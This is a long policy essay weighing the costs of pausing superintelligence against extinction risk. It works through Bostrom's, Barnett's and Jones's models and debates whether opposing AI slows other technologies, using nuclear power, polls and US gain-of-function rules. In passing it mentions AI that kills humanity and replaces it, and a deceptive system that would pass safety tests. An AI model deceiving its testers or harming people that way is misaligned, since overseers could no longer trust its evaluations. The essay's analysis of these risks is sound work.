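Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for putting extinction first in his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*. A civilisation that spread to other stars might eventually support more than 10^23 people, over ten trillion times the present population. Every year of delay in getting there wastes a huge number of possible lives. That sounds like a reason to hurry, but Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses a tiny share of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Roughly,

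delay worth accepting = extinction risk removed × length of the future.

If the future could last a billion years, reducing extinction risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of 10 million years. On this scale, the deaths during a ten-year pause are too few to change whether the pause is worthwhile.

Matthew Barnett, who co-founded the AI company Mechanize and wants AI to advance faster, thinks this argument works for asteroids but not for AI. A large enough asteroid might leave nothing on Earth that could ever settle the galaxy. AI systems that killed everyone would presumably still be running, and they might build a civilisation and settle the galaxy themselves. Barnett would consider this an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive today, but he sees it as one kind of intelligence replacing another. He therefore thinks we should weigh those eight billion lives against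 the billions that AI could save or improve.

Replacement is much better than an empty galaxy only if the AIs' lives would be worth something. They might feel nothing, and then nobody would enjoy what they built. Barnett thinks this worry is confused, because he sees no reason why only biological brains should matter morally. He may be right, but he would have to be almost certain to dismiss the astronomical argument. If there is even a 10% chance that the AIs would feel nothing, the expected loss is still a tenth as large, and a tenth of 10^23 is far more than the number of people now alive.

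Barnett's better reply is that a delay matters to the far future only if it changes something permanently. If machines will run the world eventually, it makes little difference over a billion years whether they start in 2035 or 2045. He also doubts that anyone can predict such distant effects, when experts can't agree on what a housing policy will do in twenty years. This is a good objection to a delay that only postpones the same outcome, but a delay that gave researchers time to build AIs that keep people alive would have a lasting effect. The dispute therefore depends on how much risk a delay removes.

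Barnett accepts that the answer depends on the numbers. He would support a one-year delay that reduced the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that reduced it by one.

### Counting only people now alive

We can check these trades without assuming anything about other galaxies. For people already alive, a year's delay has a cost and a benefit:

lives lost = deaths per year × share that superintelligence would prevent

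lives saved = world population × extinction risk removed.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a figure of 170,000 deaths a day from disease, ageing and other causes, or about 62 million a year. The world has about 8.2 billion people. If superintelligence would prevent every one of those deaths, the two sides are equal when

extinction risk removed = 62 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.76%.

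A one-year delay therefore saves lives on average if it lowers extinction risk by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. This calculation agrees with Barnett's judgments of his own examples. Delaying AI by one year to lower the risk by ten points would save 820 million lives on average and lose 62 million. Delaying it by ten years to lower the risk by one point would save 82 million and lose about 620 million.

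How demanding this is depends on how dangerous AI is to begin with.

| Total risk of extinction from AI | Share of it that a year's delay must remove |
|---|---|
| 1% | 76% |
| 2% | 38% |
| 20% | 4% |
| 90% | 0.8% |

Scott Aaronson estimated the danger from AI at about 2%, so a year of waiting would have to remove more than a third of it, which is a lot to expect. In a passage quoted in *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Scott Alexander put the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20%. By his estimate, the year would have to remove only 4% of the danger. Two people can therefore count the deaths from delay the same way, in both medicine and AI, and still disagree about a pause because they estimate AI's danger differently.

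They can also disagree about whether waiting helps. Barnett thinks the risk is very low and that a pause would barely reduce it. He points out that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. This is Nielsen's safety loop, which wouldn't help against the hidden faults Alexander fears. Unlike Barnett, Dario Amodei believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the danger.

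The break-even figure assumes that superintelligence would prevent every death, which it probably wouldn't. If it prevented only a tenth of them, the figure would fall to 0.08%. The calculation also counts deaths instead of years of life, and most people who die in a given year are old. If AI gave everyone who would otherwise die that year another ten years, while extinction took forty years from the average person, the break-even risk would be about 0.19%. If AI abolished ageing, this correction would mostly disappear, because everyone would stand to lose centuries.

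Some omitted factors favor moving faster. Superintelligence might relieve pain and poverty as well as prevent deaths, and a longer wait exposes people to other dangers, such as the engineered pandemics in Matt Clancy's model. Future generations are also omitted, and someone who gives them any significant weight should accept a delay for a smaller reduction in extinction risk, provided the delay doesn't make some other permanent disaster more likely.

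### Surgery or Russian roulette?

Bostrom's 2026 paper seems to reverse his 2003 position. He argues that developing superintelligence is more like risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die than like Russian roulette. Yudkowsky and Soares claim that everyone dies if anyone builds it, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

The two papers differ mainly in whose lives they count. The new one, *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist and leaves future generations for later work. Bostrom told readers on the forum LessWrong that he would not argue that this is the correct moral view, or the one he would endorse all things considered, so he can accept both papers without contradicting himself.

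His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then lengthens the average life if

(1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

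Few people want to choose between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. His formula is

best delay = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m + r) ÷ (m − n)].

Here p is the risk today, r is the rate at which research reduces it, m is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence (1/40) and n is the yearly risk with it (1/1,400). A negative answer means launching at once. For a risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the best delay is about eight months. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these results for other cases:

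| Yearly fall in the risk | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waiting achieves little if research makes no progress, and a short wait is enough if research progresses very fast. The longest delays make sense when the risk is high and falls slowly but steadily.

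These delays are too short because Bostrom's model assumes that each person's risk of death is the same every year. A yearly risk of 1/40 means that 2.5% of people now alive, or about 205 million, die each year. By Bostrom's own figure, the real number is 62 million, because most people are still far from old age. The model therefore exaggerates how many people would die during a short delay by a factor of about three. With the real rate of 0.76%, the same formula gives a delay of about eleven years in the 20% case, instead of eight months. The true answer would be a little lower, because death rates rise as the present population ages, but still about a decade.

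The 97% limit also assumes that a year of life in the 34th century is worth as much as next year. If we discount the future by 3% a year, 40 years of remaining life are worth about 18 years today, and 1,400 years are worth only about 33. The highest acceptable risk of launching now rather than never then falls to about 44%. Later versions of Bostrom's model include discounting, along with the common preference for a safe ordinary lifespan over a gamble on a very long one. He notes that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining years or die immediately.

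His practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should quickly reach the ability to build superintelligence, then pause before fully deploying it. He expects safety research to go much faster once researchers can study the actual system. In his main scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months and 25% a year for the next year, then more slowly. The best pause usually lasts between a few months and a few years, and in many cases he would hurry to reach the point where it starts.

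These assumed rates depend on researchers being able to study the actual system safely, which Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute. Bostrom's model of safety testing also assumes that a very dangerous system will usually fail its tests, so it doesn't cover the deceptive system that Alexander fears.

The surgery comparison leaves out consent. A heart patient decides whether to risk his own life, while whoever launches superintelligence decides for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse. Bostrom recognises that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. That may be true if everyone agrees about the risk, but they don't. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom, aged 58, worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65, and he calls the case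 for accelerating AI in present circumstances abhorrent.

Some readers oversimplified the paper's message. Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, summarised it as "so we should go for it". Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which is trying to build such systems. Bostrom himself says his analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

### More money or more years?

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk people should accept for faster growth. The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. For example, a second coat is worth less than the first, and a tenth is worth hardly anything.

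In his simple model, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. A year of an American's life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. A 1% chance of death is therefore as bad as losing 6% of a year's consumption, and people should accept it for 10% growth. As they get richer, though, life becomes more valuable relative to extra consumption. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the harm from the risk equals the benefit of the growth, and they should switch the AI off.

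If each doubling of consumption is equally valuable, as in the logarithmic utility of the Kelly formula, people should run the AI for 40 years, until they are 55 times richer, and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the AI's yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start at all. Jones admits that he made up both yearly risks, but they show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

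In his second model, humanity faces the danger only once, when AI is introduced, and either dies immediately or survives and enjoys the benefits from then on. Economists use γ (gamma) for how quickly extra consumption loses value. The table shows the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | AI raises growth from 2% to 10% | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About 1 (loses value slowly) | 35% | 57% |
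| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 (loses value quickly) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

The middle row is easy to reproduce. When γ is 2, the value of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption compared with today's. A year is worth 6 now, and even infinite wealth could only raise that to 7. Adding up all future years gives

total value = 7 ÷ (d + m) − 1 ÷ (d + m + g),

where d is a 1% discount on the future (after allowing for births), m is the death rate and g is growth. Without AI, m is 1% and g is 2%, so the total is 350 − 25 = 325. With 10% growth it rises to about 342. The gamble is worth taking if the risk is below 1 − 325/342, or about 4.9%. If AI also cuts the death rate to 0.5%, the total rises to 458 and the acceptable risk to 1 − 325/458, or 29%.

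Longer lives change the answer so much because extra years don't lose value the way extra goods do. Someone who is already rich gains little from another television but a great deal from another healthy decade. In slides from November 2025, Jones (2025) argued that only a person's total risk of death matters, whether the cause is cancer or AI.

This is a problem for selective accelerationists who want to cure ageing. They can't say that longer lives justify almost any risk in a laboratory and then ignore longer lives when they weigh the risks of AI. But the 29% depends on Jones's assumption that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% for ever, which credits AI with every future fall. If ordinary medicine brought the rate down to 0.75%, the same formula would give about 18%. If ordinary medicine could halve it too, AI's only advantage would be faster growth, and the acceptable risk would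 be back below 5%.

Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. Many people strongly disagree, and he accepts that their view could justify more caution. When he gives the future more weight, the extinction risk he finds acceptable falls if AI only makes people richer, but rises to about 90% if AI halves the death rate, because every later generation would also live longer.

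He mentions that waiting might make AI safer but doesn't model it. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended the model to include pauses. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind the original results, and the corrected results support a pause in some cases.

Spending on safety may reduce the risk from AI with less loss than waiting would. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the fact that people would each pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. In most of his scenarios, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP every year on reducing the danger from AI, even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States that is roughly $300 billion a year, about 3,000 times the $100 million that the Institute for Progress reports for current safety research. The estimate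 depends on whether the money would make AI safer, but someone who opposes a pause because of the deaths it would cause has good reason to support this spending.

### What people would have without superintelligence

The objection is much weaker if people can get most of the benefits another way. If narrow AI programs, such as those that search for antibiotics or predict protein shapes, could prevent half of the deaths that superintelligence would prevent, the break-even risk for a year's delay would fall from 0.76% to 0.38%.

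Barnett expects general-purpose AI agents, which can replace human workers in many jobs, to do far more for health than specialised tools, because new medicine depends on the whole economy. For example, more medical research in 1925 wouldn't have given hospitals MRI scanners, because the scanners also needed an industry that could produce liquid helium in large quantities. He adds that general AI is both useful and dangerous because it can do almost any job, so removing the danger would also remove some of the usefulness.

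That is a serious difficulty for anyone who promises the same cures at the same speed. But the case for excepting AI requires only that a substantial share of the benefits come from other sources, and general AI below the level of superintelligence could provide some of them. Bostrom concedes that if people became confident that ordinary medicine would cut age-related decline by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch superintelligence, because most people now alive would still be there to benefit. He gives no probability for such a breakthrough. Selective accelerationists who push for faster research on ageing are therefore also helping to reduce the harm of delaying superintelligence.

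In *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, Jeffrey Heninger asks us to imagine telling someone in 1978 that no nuclear power station started in the United States from then on would be finished before 2023. Nuclear power was supposed to be the energy of the future, so the listener might have expected a war, an economic collapse or a police state. None of these happened. The industry's stagnation probably slowed growth somewhat, but other industries kept improving people's lives.

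Heninger expects much the same if governments stop superintelligence. He thinks people who work in technology overestimate how much of progress depends on their industry, as people in Detroit in 1950 probably did with the car industry. The whole information sector, including traditional media, produces only about 5.5% of American GDP. He is particularly hopeful about nuclear fusion and space settlement, and he expects the median person to be much wealthier in a century even without superintelligence.

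Heninger is partly answering Alexander, who is far more pessimistic about a world without AI. Alexander thinks there is a better than 50% chance that it will end up "dead or careening towards Venezuela" within a century, through engineered pandemics, economic stagnation or political decay. Spread evenly, that is about 0.7% a year, nearly as much as the break-even risk. But Alexander expects these problems to take a few generations to become critical, so the first years of a pause would add much less danger, which is why he supports short, carefully designed pauses. Heninger considers all of these problems real but thinks none has anywhere near a 50% chance of causing ruin.

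The example of nuclear power supports only half of Heninger's argument. It shows that a country can stop building a promising technology without collapsing, but not that few people died because of the delay. Advocates of nuclear power believe the delay led to many deaths from coal smoke. The economic comparison is weaker too, because reactors only supplied electricity, while superintelligence might speed up research in every industry.

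### Can people undo a delay?

If governments wait ten years and decide they were too cautious, they can still build superintelligence, but nobody can try again if it kills everyone. Jones reports that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman have shown, more generally, that it can be best to delay adopting a transformative technology when its harms are partly irreversible.

A delay is irreversible for the people who die during it. Waiting helps only if people learn something or prepare better in the meantime. After a decade without safety research, hundreds of millions of people would have died and the choice would be the same as before.

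Bostrom also fears that a short moratorium could become permanent. He compares it to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Each new generation of leaders might prefer to leave the danger to the next, especially if a single international body controlled the decision and no competitor could force it to proceed. A pause might also move the work to less careful countries or to militaries. If chips kept improving during the pause, its end could bring a sudden and dangerous jump in AI capability.

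Bostrom is least worried about a pause in which the leading developer uses its lead to take extra precautions and has to resume development when a rival catches up. Such a pause is very unlikely to become permanent, but it is also short. He writes that nobody can tell who is ahead now and that any lead is only a few months.

The history of American nuclear power supports both his fear of a permanent ban and Heninger's optimism. Regulators never meant to stop the industry permanently, but the United States took more than forty years to start seriously loosening the rules. Heninger finds that most past pauses on a technology for which there is good evidence lasted about 50 years. If a pause on AI lasted that long, about 3 billion people would die at the present rate. By the simple calculation above, the pause would have to reduce the risk of extinction by nearly 38 percentage points to save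 more than that many people now alive. Yudkowsky and Soares could accept even a 50-year pause, because they think the risk is close to 100%. Someone who puts the risk at 20% could not justify a pause that long by counting people now alive, although they might still easily justify one of a year or two.

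## Does opposing one technology slow the others?

Estimates of how many people would die during a pause in AI include only those whom AI might have saved. They leave out anyone who would die if the campaign against superintelligence also delayed reactors, vaccines and drugs for ageing. If it did, selective accelerationists would be harming the causes they want to help. Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that some of their critics believe they are doing so.

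He described the belief in June 2023, just after Tyler Cowen and Marc Andreessen, both of whom he admires, had answered warnings about AI with arguments he found bizarrely poor. He guessed that they held a one-dial view, in which politics has a single dial for progress. Turning the dial up lets people build houses and power stations and develop new medicines without asking many officials for permission, while turning it down means they need permission for everything, which slows everything down.

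On this view, advocates would ideally support progress in general and make an exception for anything that might kill everyone. But the public can't keep such a narrow exception in mind, so people hear a warning about AI as a complaint about progress. Governments respond by restricting all technology a little more. Their new rules for AI protect established companies and hamper ordinary uses without preventing a catastrophe. Someone who believes this should praise progress in public and raise worries about extinction in private, with officials and AI companies.

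Someone who believes in the dial can think superintelligence is dangerous and still consider it unwise to say so in public. This position is easy to confuse with a much worse argument. In *The Techno-Optimist's Fallacy*, the blogger Matthew Yglesias describes people who conclude that every technology is good because technology has been good on the whole.

### Covid and blunt messages

Mowshowitz's main example is the pandemic. Governments could have weighed each measure separately, comparing its burdens with the number of infections it prevented. Instead, he writes, two sides fought over whether to do more or less about Covid overall.

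In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson proposed allowing small groups to infect themselves deliberately and then isolate, to control the pace of infections. Cowen replied that in practice this would amount to letting the virus spread, as he thought the Netherlands and Sweden were doing. Hanson objected that he had asked only for permission, not a government programme. Cowen answered that "only a very blunt set of messages can be sent". The exchange is good evidence that Cowen has reasoned the way Mowshowitz describes, though about an epidemic rather than AI.

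The pandemic also provides evidence against the view. Over time, people learned to distinguish outdoor gatherings from indoor ones and worried less about surfaces. Mowshowitz credits those who kept saying they supported the sensible version of a rule and opposed the silly one. One of his readers blamed the crude debate on officials who assumed the public was stupid. The officials said masks didn't work, when they could have said masks were scarce and hospitals needed them first. If the reader is right, belief in the dial is partly self-fulfilling, because people who expect nobody to understand an exception won't bother to explain it.

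### What Cowen and Andreessen wrote

The one-dial view is Mowshowitz's interpretation of the two men, and neither stated it in the pieces he was answering. In *What the AI ‘extinction’ warning gets wrong*, Cowen criticised the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction without claiming that it would slow other technologies. He expected it to speed up AI. He argued that the more people talk about extinction, the more likely national security officials are to take over from ordinary regulators, and those officials will want American AI to stay ahead of everyone else's.

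Cowen's other complaints were about tactics. Most of the best-known signatories lived on the West Coast, with a few in Toronto and Britain, so a congressman's aide might wonder why community bankers and car dealers were missing. The signatories recommended no policies, whereas scientists who saw an asteroid coming would have suggested ways to deflect it. They also compared AI with pandemics, for which the United States was still unprepared after more than a million deaths. Cowen added that he didn't think the current path of AI posed a risk of extinction.

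He does worry about government power. *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023) reproduces a summary of his views, according to which people who fear AI are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state because of an uncertain risk. This fits the one-dial view, but someone who believed the state would use its new powers only on AI could say the same.

Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reports that Andreessen told an interviewer he wrote his June 2023 essay because a "hysterical freakout" over AI had reached Washington, so he did intend to change the political mood. Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, divides supporters of AI regulation into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers", after the Baptists who wanted the United States to ban alcohol because they sincerely thought it was ruining society, and the bootleggers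 who wanted the ban because they made money selling alcohol illegally. He expects sincere critics of AI to win new rules that large AI companies then use to keep out competitors. He cites as a precedent the banking reform of 2010, after which the banks that had been "too big to fail" became much larger.

This matches the part of the one-dial view that concerns AI itself. The essay offers much less on other technologies. The slippery slope that Andreessen calls "an inevitability" is about speech. He thinks that once a government or company has a system for removing the worst content, activists and agencies will demand that it remove more and more. He doesn't argue that limits on chatbots would lead to limits on reactors.

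Later in the essay, he writes that hacking, theft and making bioweapons are already crimes, and that if someone finds a new harmful use for AI, "we ban that use". The one-dial view rules out such a ban. Banning one use of AI is at least as narrow an exception as banning superintelligence.

Andreessen's manifesto appeared four months after Mowshowitz's essay and fits the theory better. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) summarises it as arguing that people who dwell on the harms of new technologies risk missing breakthroughs as large as fertilisers, electricity and vaccines. The manifesto's list of enemies includes "tech ethics".

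Cowen and Andreessen discussed this in a16z's *America Needs More Techno-Optimism* (2024). Cowen asked how to speed up the deployment of "everything", because AI, energy and biomedicine were increasingly connected. Andreessen blamed layers of regulation for slower productivity growth since the 1960s. But he said a drug designed by AI should need the same approval as any other drug, so he doesn't seem to want every restriction lifted.

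A simpler explanation is that Cowen and Andreessen meant what they wrote. Cowen said he didn't believe AI posed a risk of extinction, and Andreessen called the idea that AI would decide to kill people a "category error", arguing that a machine isn't alive and so doesn't want anything. Neither view depends on a theory about dials. Mowshowitz may have looked for a hidden strategy because he found it hard to accept that intelligent people held these views sincerely.

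### What Mowshowitz would do

Mowshowitz would much rather society encouraged or discouraged each technology separately. He would encourage housing, solar power and shipping between American ports, and discourage gain-of-function research and chemical weapons. He thinks the view that society can only encourage or discourage technologies together is incomplete but contains a lot of truth.

If all technology had to speed up or slow down together, he would speed it up about as much as possible, even though he thinks AI might kill everyone. He expects a richer and more hopeful society to make better decisions, including about AI. People who can't afford a home and see no good future ahead have little reason to make sacrifices to protect the future. He also thinks many enthusiasts cling to AI because they have lost the fight to build in other fields. If building in those fields were easy, they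 might be more willing to accept caution about AI.

That is a surprising choice for someone so worried about superintelligence, and whether it makes sense depends on timing. New homes take years to build, and a more hopeful political mood takes longer still. If superintelligence is five years away, speeding up technology in general brings the danger nearer before most of these benefits arrive. His argument is much better if superintelligence is fifty years away.

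Since he believes both sides want progress and want to survive, Mowshowitz suggests several trades between them:

- Both could drop their rhetorical poses and investigate how far the one-dial view is true.
- People worried about extinction could concentrate on persuading companies and officials directly, and believers in the dial could help them in private.
- The worried side could ask less often for a slowdown and more often for money to make AI safe. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton had suggested spending as much on safety as on making AI more capable.
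- The worried side could campaign harder for housing, energy, medicine and everyday uses of AI. The other side could move its own campaigning to those fields and decline to discuss extinction in public, instead of using arguments it knows to be bad.

Selective accelerationists already want most of what they would have to support under the last trade, so Andreessen may see little reason to make concessions in return. Neither side has a leader whom the others obey, so nobody can make promises on its behalf. And if Andreessen sincerely believes that AI can't want to kill anyone, he isn't using arguments he knows to be bad, so he has nothing to give up in that part of the trade.

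### How safety rules grow

Brian Chau's *The Enemies of Progress* uses the history of nuclear power to argue against even modest rules for AI. Chau says that its opponents used fears about outdated reactors to pass the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974, which created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He writes that they promised sensible guardrails, but the commission became a de facto ban that lasted fifty years. He fears that guardrails on AI would have the same result.

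"Ban" is too strong, since the commission did license the two new Vogtle reactors. But a regulator can stop most construction without forbidding it, even if the people who wrote the first rules didn't intend that. Advocates of a limited pause should plan for this, for example by writing an end date into the law so that the restriction lapses unless legislators vote to renew it.

Even if Chau is right about reactors, his example shows restrictions growing within one industry, and the one-dial view is true only if they spread to others. American computing grew enormously in the decades when the nuclear industry stagnated, although both relied on physicists and engineers and both had worried the public. Chau himself mentions that Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up Covid vaccines, freed mRNA technology from the usual delays. The government can therefore speed up one technology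 without speeding up another.

Chau identifies a real connection between technologies. He describes existing regulation as a spider's web that catches newcomers. Energy permits limit how much electricity AI companies can get for training, and copyright law may limit their data. Here, rules for one industry slow another that buys from it, regardless of public attitudes.

If slow permits for power stations hold back AI, then faster permits will speed it up. Chau doesn't mention this difficulty for selective accelerationists. Andreessen hopes that data centres will be good customers for new reactors. Yudkowsky and Soares want more nuclear power and no superintelligence, but getting only the nuclear power might help the companies they want to stop. They would need direct limits on AI, such as their proposed limit on chips, because cheap electricity is of little use to a company that isn't allowed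 to run the chips.

Chau ends by dividing people into friends and enemies of technology. One reader replied that Chau's "dangerous fringe", who want to slow AI research, includes pioneers of the field. The division also doesn't account for someone who wants to build a hundred reactors and ban superintelligence.

### Dynamism and stasis

In 2025 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, offered a less hostile account of the quarrel, borrowed from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*. Postrel contrasts dynamism, "a world of constant creation, discovery, and competition", with stasis, in which people value stability and want someone to plan and control the future. Dynamists expect good things to come from many people trying many ideas, so they dislike giving anyone the power to decide which ideas are allowed.

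Toner applies the contrast to work on AI safety. Many proposals would reduce the number of companies building AI, or have a government or even a single superintelligence watch over everyone else. These solutions are stasist, though some of their supporters are libertarians on most other subjects. On this account, enthusiasts may object to the remedy even when they don't dispute the danger. Toner also notes that some newer safety work is more dynamist.

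This explains some of the hostility better than the one-dial view does. A dynamist may oppose a licensing system for AI because he dislikes giving so much power to whoever issues the licences, as Buterin does, even if he doesn't fear that licensing will spread to housing.

David Manheim, who studies catastrophic risks, agrees that Toner has found an important difference but thinks people confuse two things when they talk about "progress". One is building more of what people already understand, such as homes, power lines and ports. The other is introducing technologies that change how society works, such as advanced AI and synthetic biology. He wants far fewer obstacles to the first but thinks society should decide, deliberately and collectively, whether to proceed with the second.

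His reason comes from game theory. People cooperate more easily when they expect to deal with each other again under the same rules. Suppose, for illustration, that two firms each earn 3 a year by trading honestly. A firm that cheats earns 5 once, and after that each firm earns only 1 a year because neither trusts the other. If *w* is the chance that the arrangement lasts another year, honesty pays when

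3 ÷ (1 − *w*) ≥ 5 + *w* ÷ (1 − *w*),

which is true when *w* is at least 0.5. With a 90% chance of another year, an honest firm can expect to earn 30 in total and a cheat 14. With a 30% chance, the honest firm expects about 4.3 and the cheat about 5.4. If technology keeps changing the business so fast that nobody expects today's arrangements to last, more people will cheat.

Manheim uses Postrel's own principles to argue against her. Postrel wants people to be free to experiment within rules that are understandable, lasting and enforceable, but very fast change makes lasting rules difficult to keep. Dynamists also have reason to avoid some new technologies because they could end experimentation altogether, by causing extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

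He doesn't conclude that everything should happen at a medium speed. That would slow useful building and still let dangerous technologies through.

It is hard to predict which technologies will change how society works. Manheim's example is the car, which seemed to be just a faster way to travel. It also let young people escape supervision by their parents and neighbours, and he credits it with indirectly creating the counterculture of the 1950s and the sexual revolution. Few people could have foreseen these effects. He puts longevity among the fields that society should favour, but a drug that kept people healthy to 150 would change society at least as much as the car did, by upsetting pensions, careers, inheritance and marriage. His argument therefore seems to apply to some of the technologies that selective accelerationists most want.

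### Do the same people oppose everything?

In American polls, concern about AI and support for nuclear power have both risen, so attitudes to technology do not all move in the same direction. In spring 2025 the Pew Research Center asked about 5,000 adults whether they favoured more nuclear power plants to generate electricity, and 59% did, up from 43% in 2020. In June 2025 it asked a similar number how they felt about the increased use of AI in daily life. Half were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and 10% were more excited than concerned.

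This doesn't quite refute the one-dial view. Higher energy prices or worry about the climate might have raised support for reactors by more than fear of AI lowered it. But if fear of AI did lower support, the effect was too weak to prevent a 16-point rise in five years.

Support for technology doesn't divide consistently by party either. In the Pew surveys, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to favour new reactors, by 69% to 52%, while the two parties were almost equally concerned about AI. When Pew asked about 5,000 adults in October 2025 whether healthy children should have to be vaccinated to attend public schools, well over four in five Democrats said yes, but only about half of Republicans did. Some people who said no may like vaccines but dislike mandates.

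The best comparison for gene editing is an older survey, from November 2021, in which Pew asked Americans about its widespread use to greatly reduce a baby's risk of serious disease. Thirty per cent thought this would be a good idea for society, 30% thought it would be a bad idea, and most of the rest weren't sure.

None of these results shows whether the same people oppose several technologies. People who dislike every technology can go unnoticed in party averages, and there doesn't seem to be a 2025 or 2026 survey that asked the same people about reactors, vaccines, gene editing and AI and reported how their answers overlapped.

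We can still work out limits for two of them. In an autumn 2025 poll of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for that position, so its wording may have helped. In the Pew survey, 41% did not favour more reactors. Even if every one of those people also wanted to hold back superhuman AI, that leaves

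64% − 41% = 23%

who want to hold it back and also favour more reactors. That would be about 60 million American adults. If the two opinions were unrelated, the figure would be about 38% (0.64 × 0.59). A survey that put both questions to the same people could therefore test the one-dial view quite well. A result close to 23% would support it, and a result of 38% or more would count heavily against it.

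Older research on individuals suggests that people reject different technologies for different reasons. In *Not All Skepticism Is Equal* (2018), Rutjens and colleagues found that religiosity and concern about moral purity best predicted doubts about vaccines, while neither religion nor politics explained doubts about genetically modified food. But people who understood science better were more likely to accept both. The research didn't cover nuclear reactors or AI.

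People who think opposing one technology slows the others could reply that voters' opinions matter less than what politicians do with them. Most voters have no detailed opinion on reactor licensing or drug approval, and a small organised group can block a project that most people like. A senator who wins votes by attacking AI companies might attack drug companies next, even if his supporters are happy with their medicines.

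## Have governments held back one technology while speeding others?

Since 2025 the Trump administration has cut off federal money for gain-of-function research while promoting nuclear reactors and AI. American policy on dangerous pathogens predates the administration and has changed direction several times.

### The 2014 pause and its end

In October 2014 the Obama administration paused new federal funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza or the deadly coronaviruses SARS and MERS more harmful to mammals or better at spreading between them through the air. The CDC's mistakes with anthrax and bird flu had come to light that summer. Officials also asked scientists with existing grants or private money to stop such work voluntarily. Francis Collins, then the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research,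 later said that the pause had halted 21 projects and that his agency had made exceptions for ten of them.

NIH lifted the pause in December 2017. From then on, a panel at the health department reviewed proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens. The panel had to consider whether the benefits justified the risks and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question. In 2019 the journal *Science* reported that the department had approved flu experiments by Kawaoka and Fouchier, whose ferret studies had started the dispute. The department didn't publish its reasons, and Lipsitch and Inglesby objected to the secrecy.

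The Biden administration issued a broader policy in May 2024. According to NIH, it replaced four earlier documents from 2012, 2014 and 2017. COGR, a council of research universities, wrote that the policy "vastly expands" the number of agents and experiments that need review. An agency could still fund a dangerous experiment if reviewers thought it worthwhile.

That policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order telling officials to replace it and, in the meantime, to suspend federally funded work that might be dangerous. In June, NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025) gave instructions for terminating or suspending projects. Researchers then had less than two weeks to report any other work that met the new definition, according to the Washington Examiner's *NIH terminates risky ‘gain of function’ research ‘effective immediately’*.

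The order gave officials 120 days to write the replacement, but they took more than fourteen months. Researchers whose projects NIH had suspended in June 2025 waited over a year to learn the permanent rules. Bostrom worried that a short moratorium can outlast its purpose, and this was a small example.

### What the 2026 policy forbids

The U.S. government announced the replacement policy on 28 July 2026. In a statement, *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), NIH director Jay Bhattacharya calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on dangerous gain-of-function research.

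The U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding an experiment if it could have "significant negative societal consequences" and also seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes:

- making a biological agent more harmful;
- weakening useful immunity or the effect of a vaccine;
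- making the agent resist drugs or escape detection;
- making it more stable or easier to spread;
- changing which hosts or tissues it can infect;
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
- recreating an agent that is extinct or eradicated.

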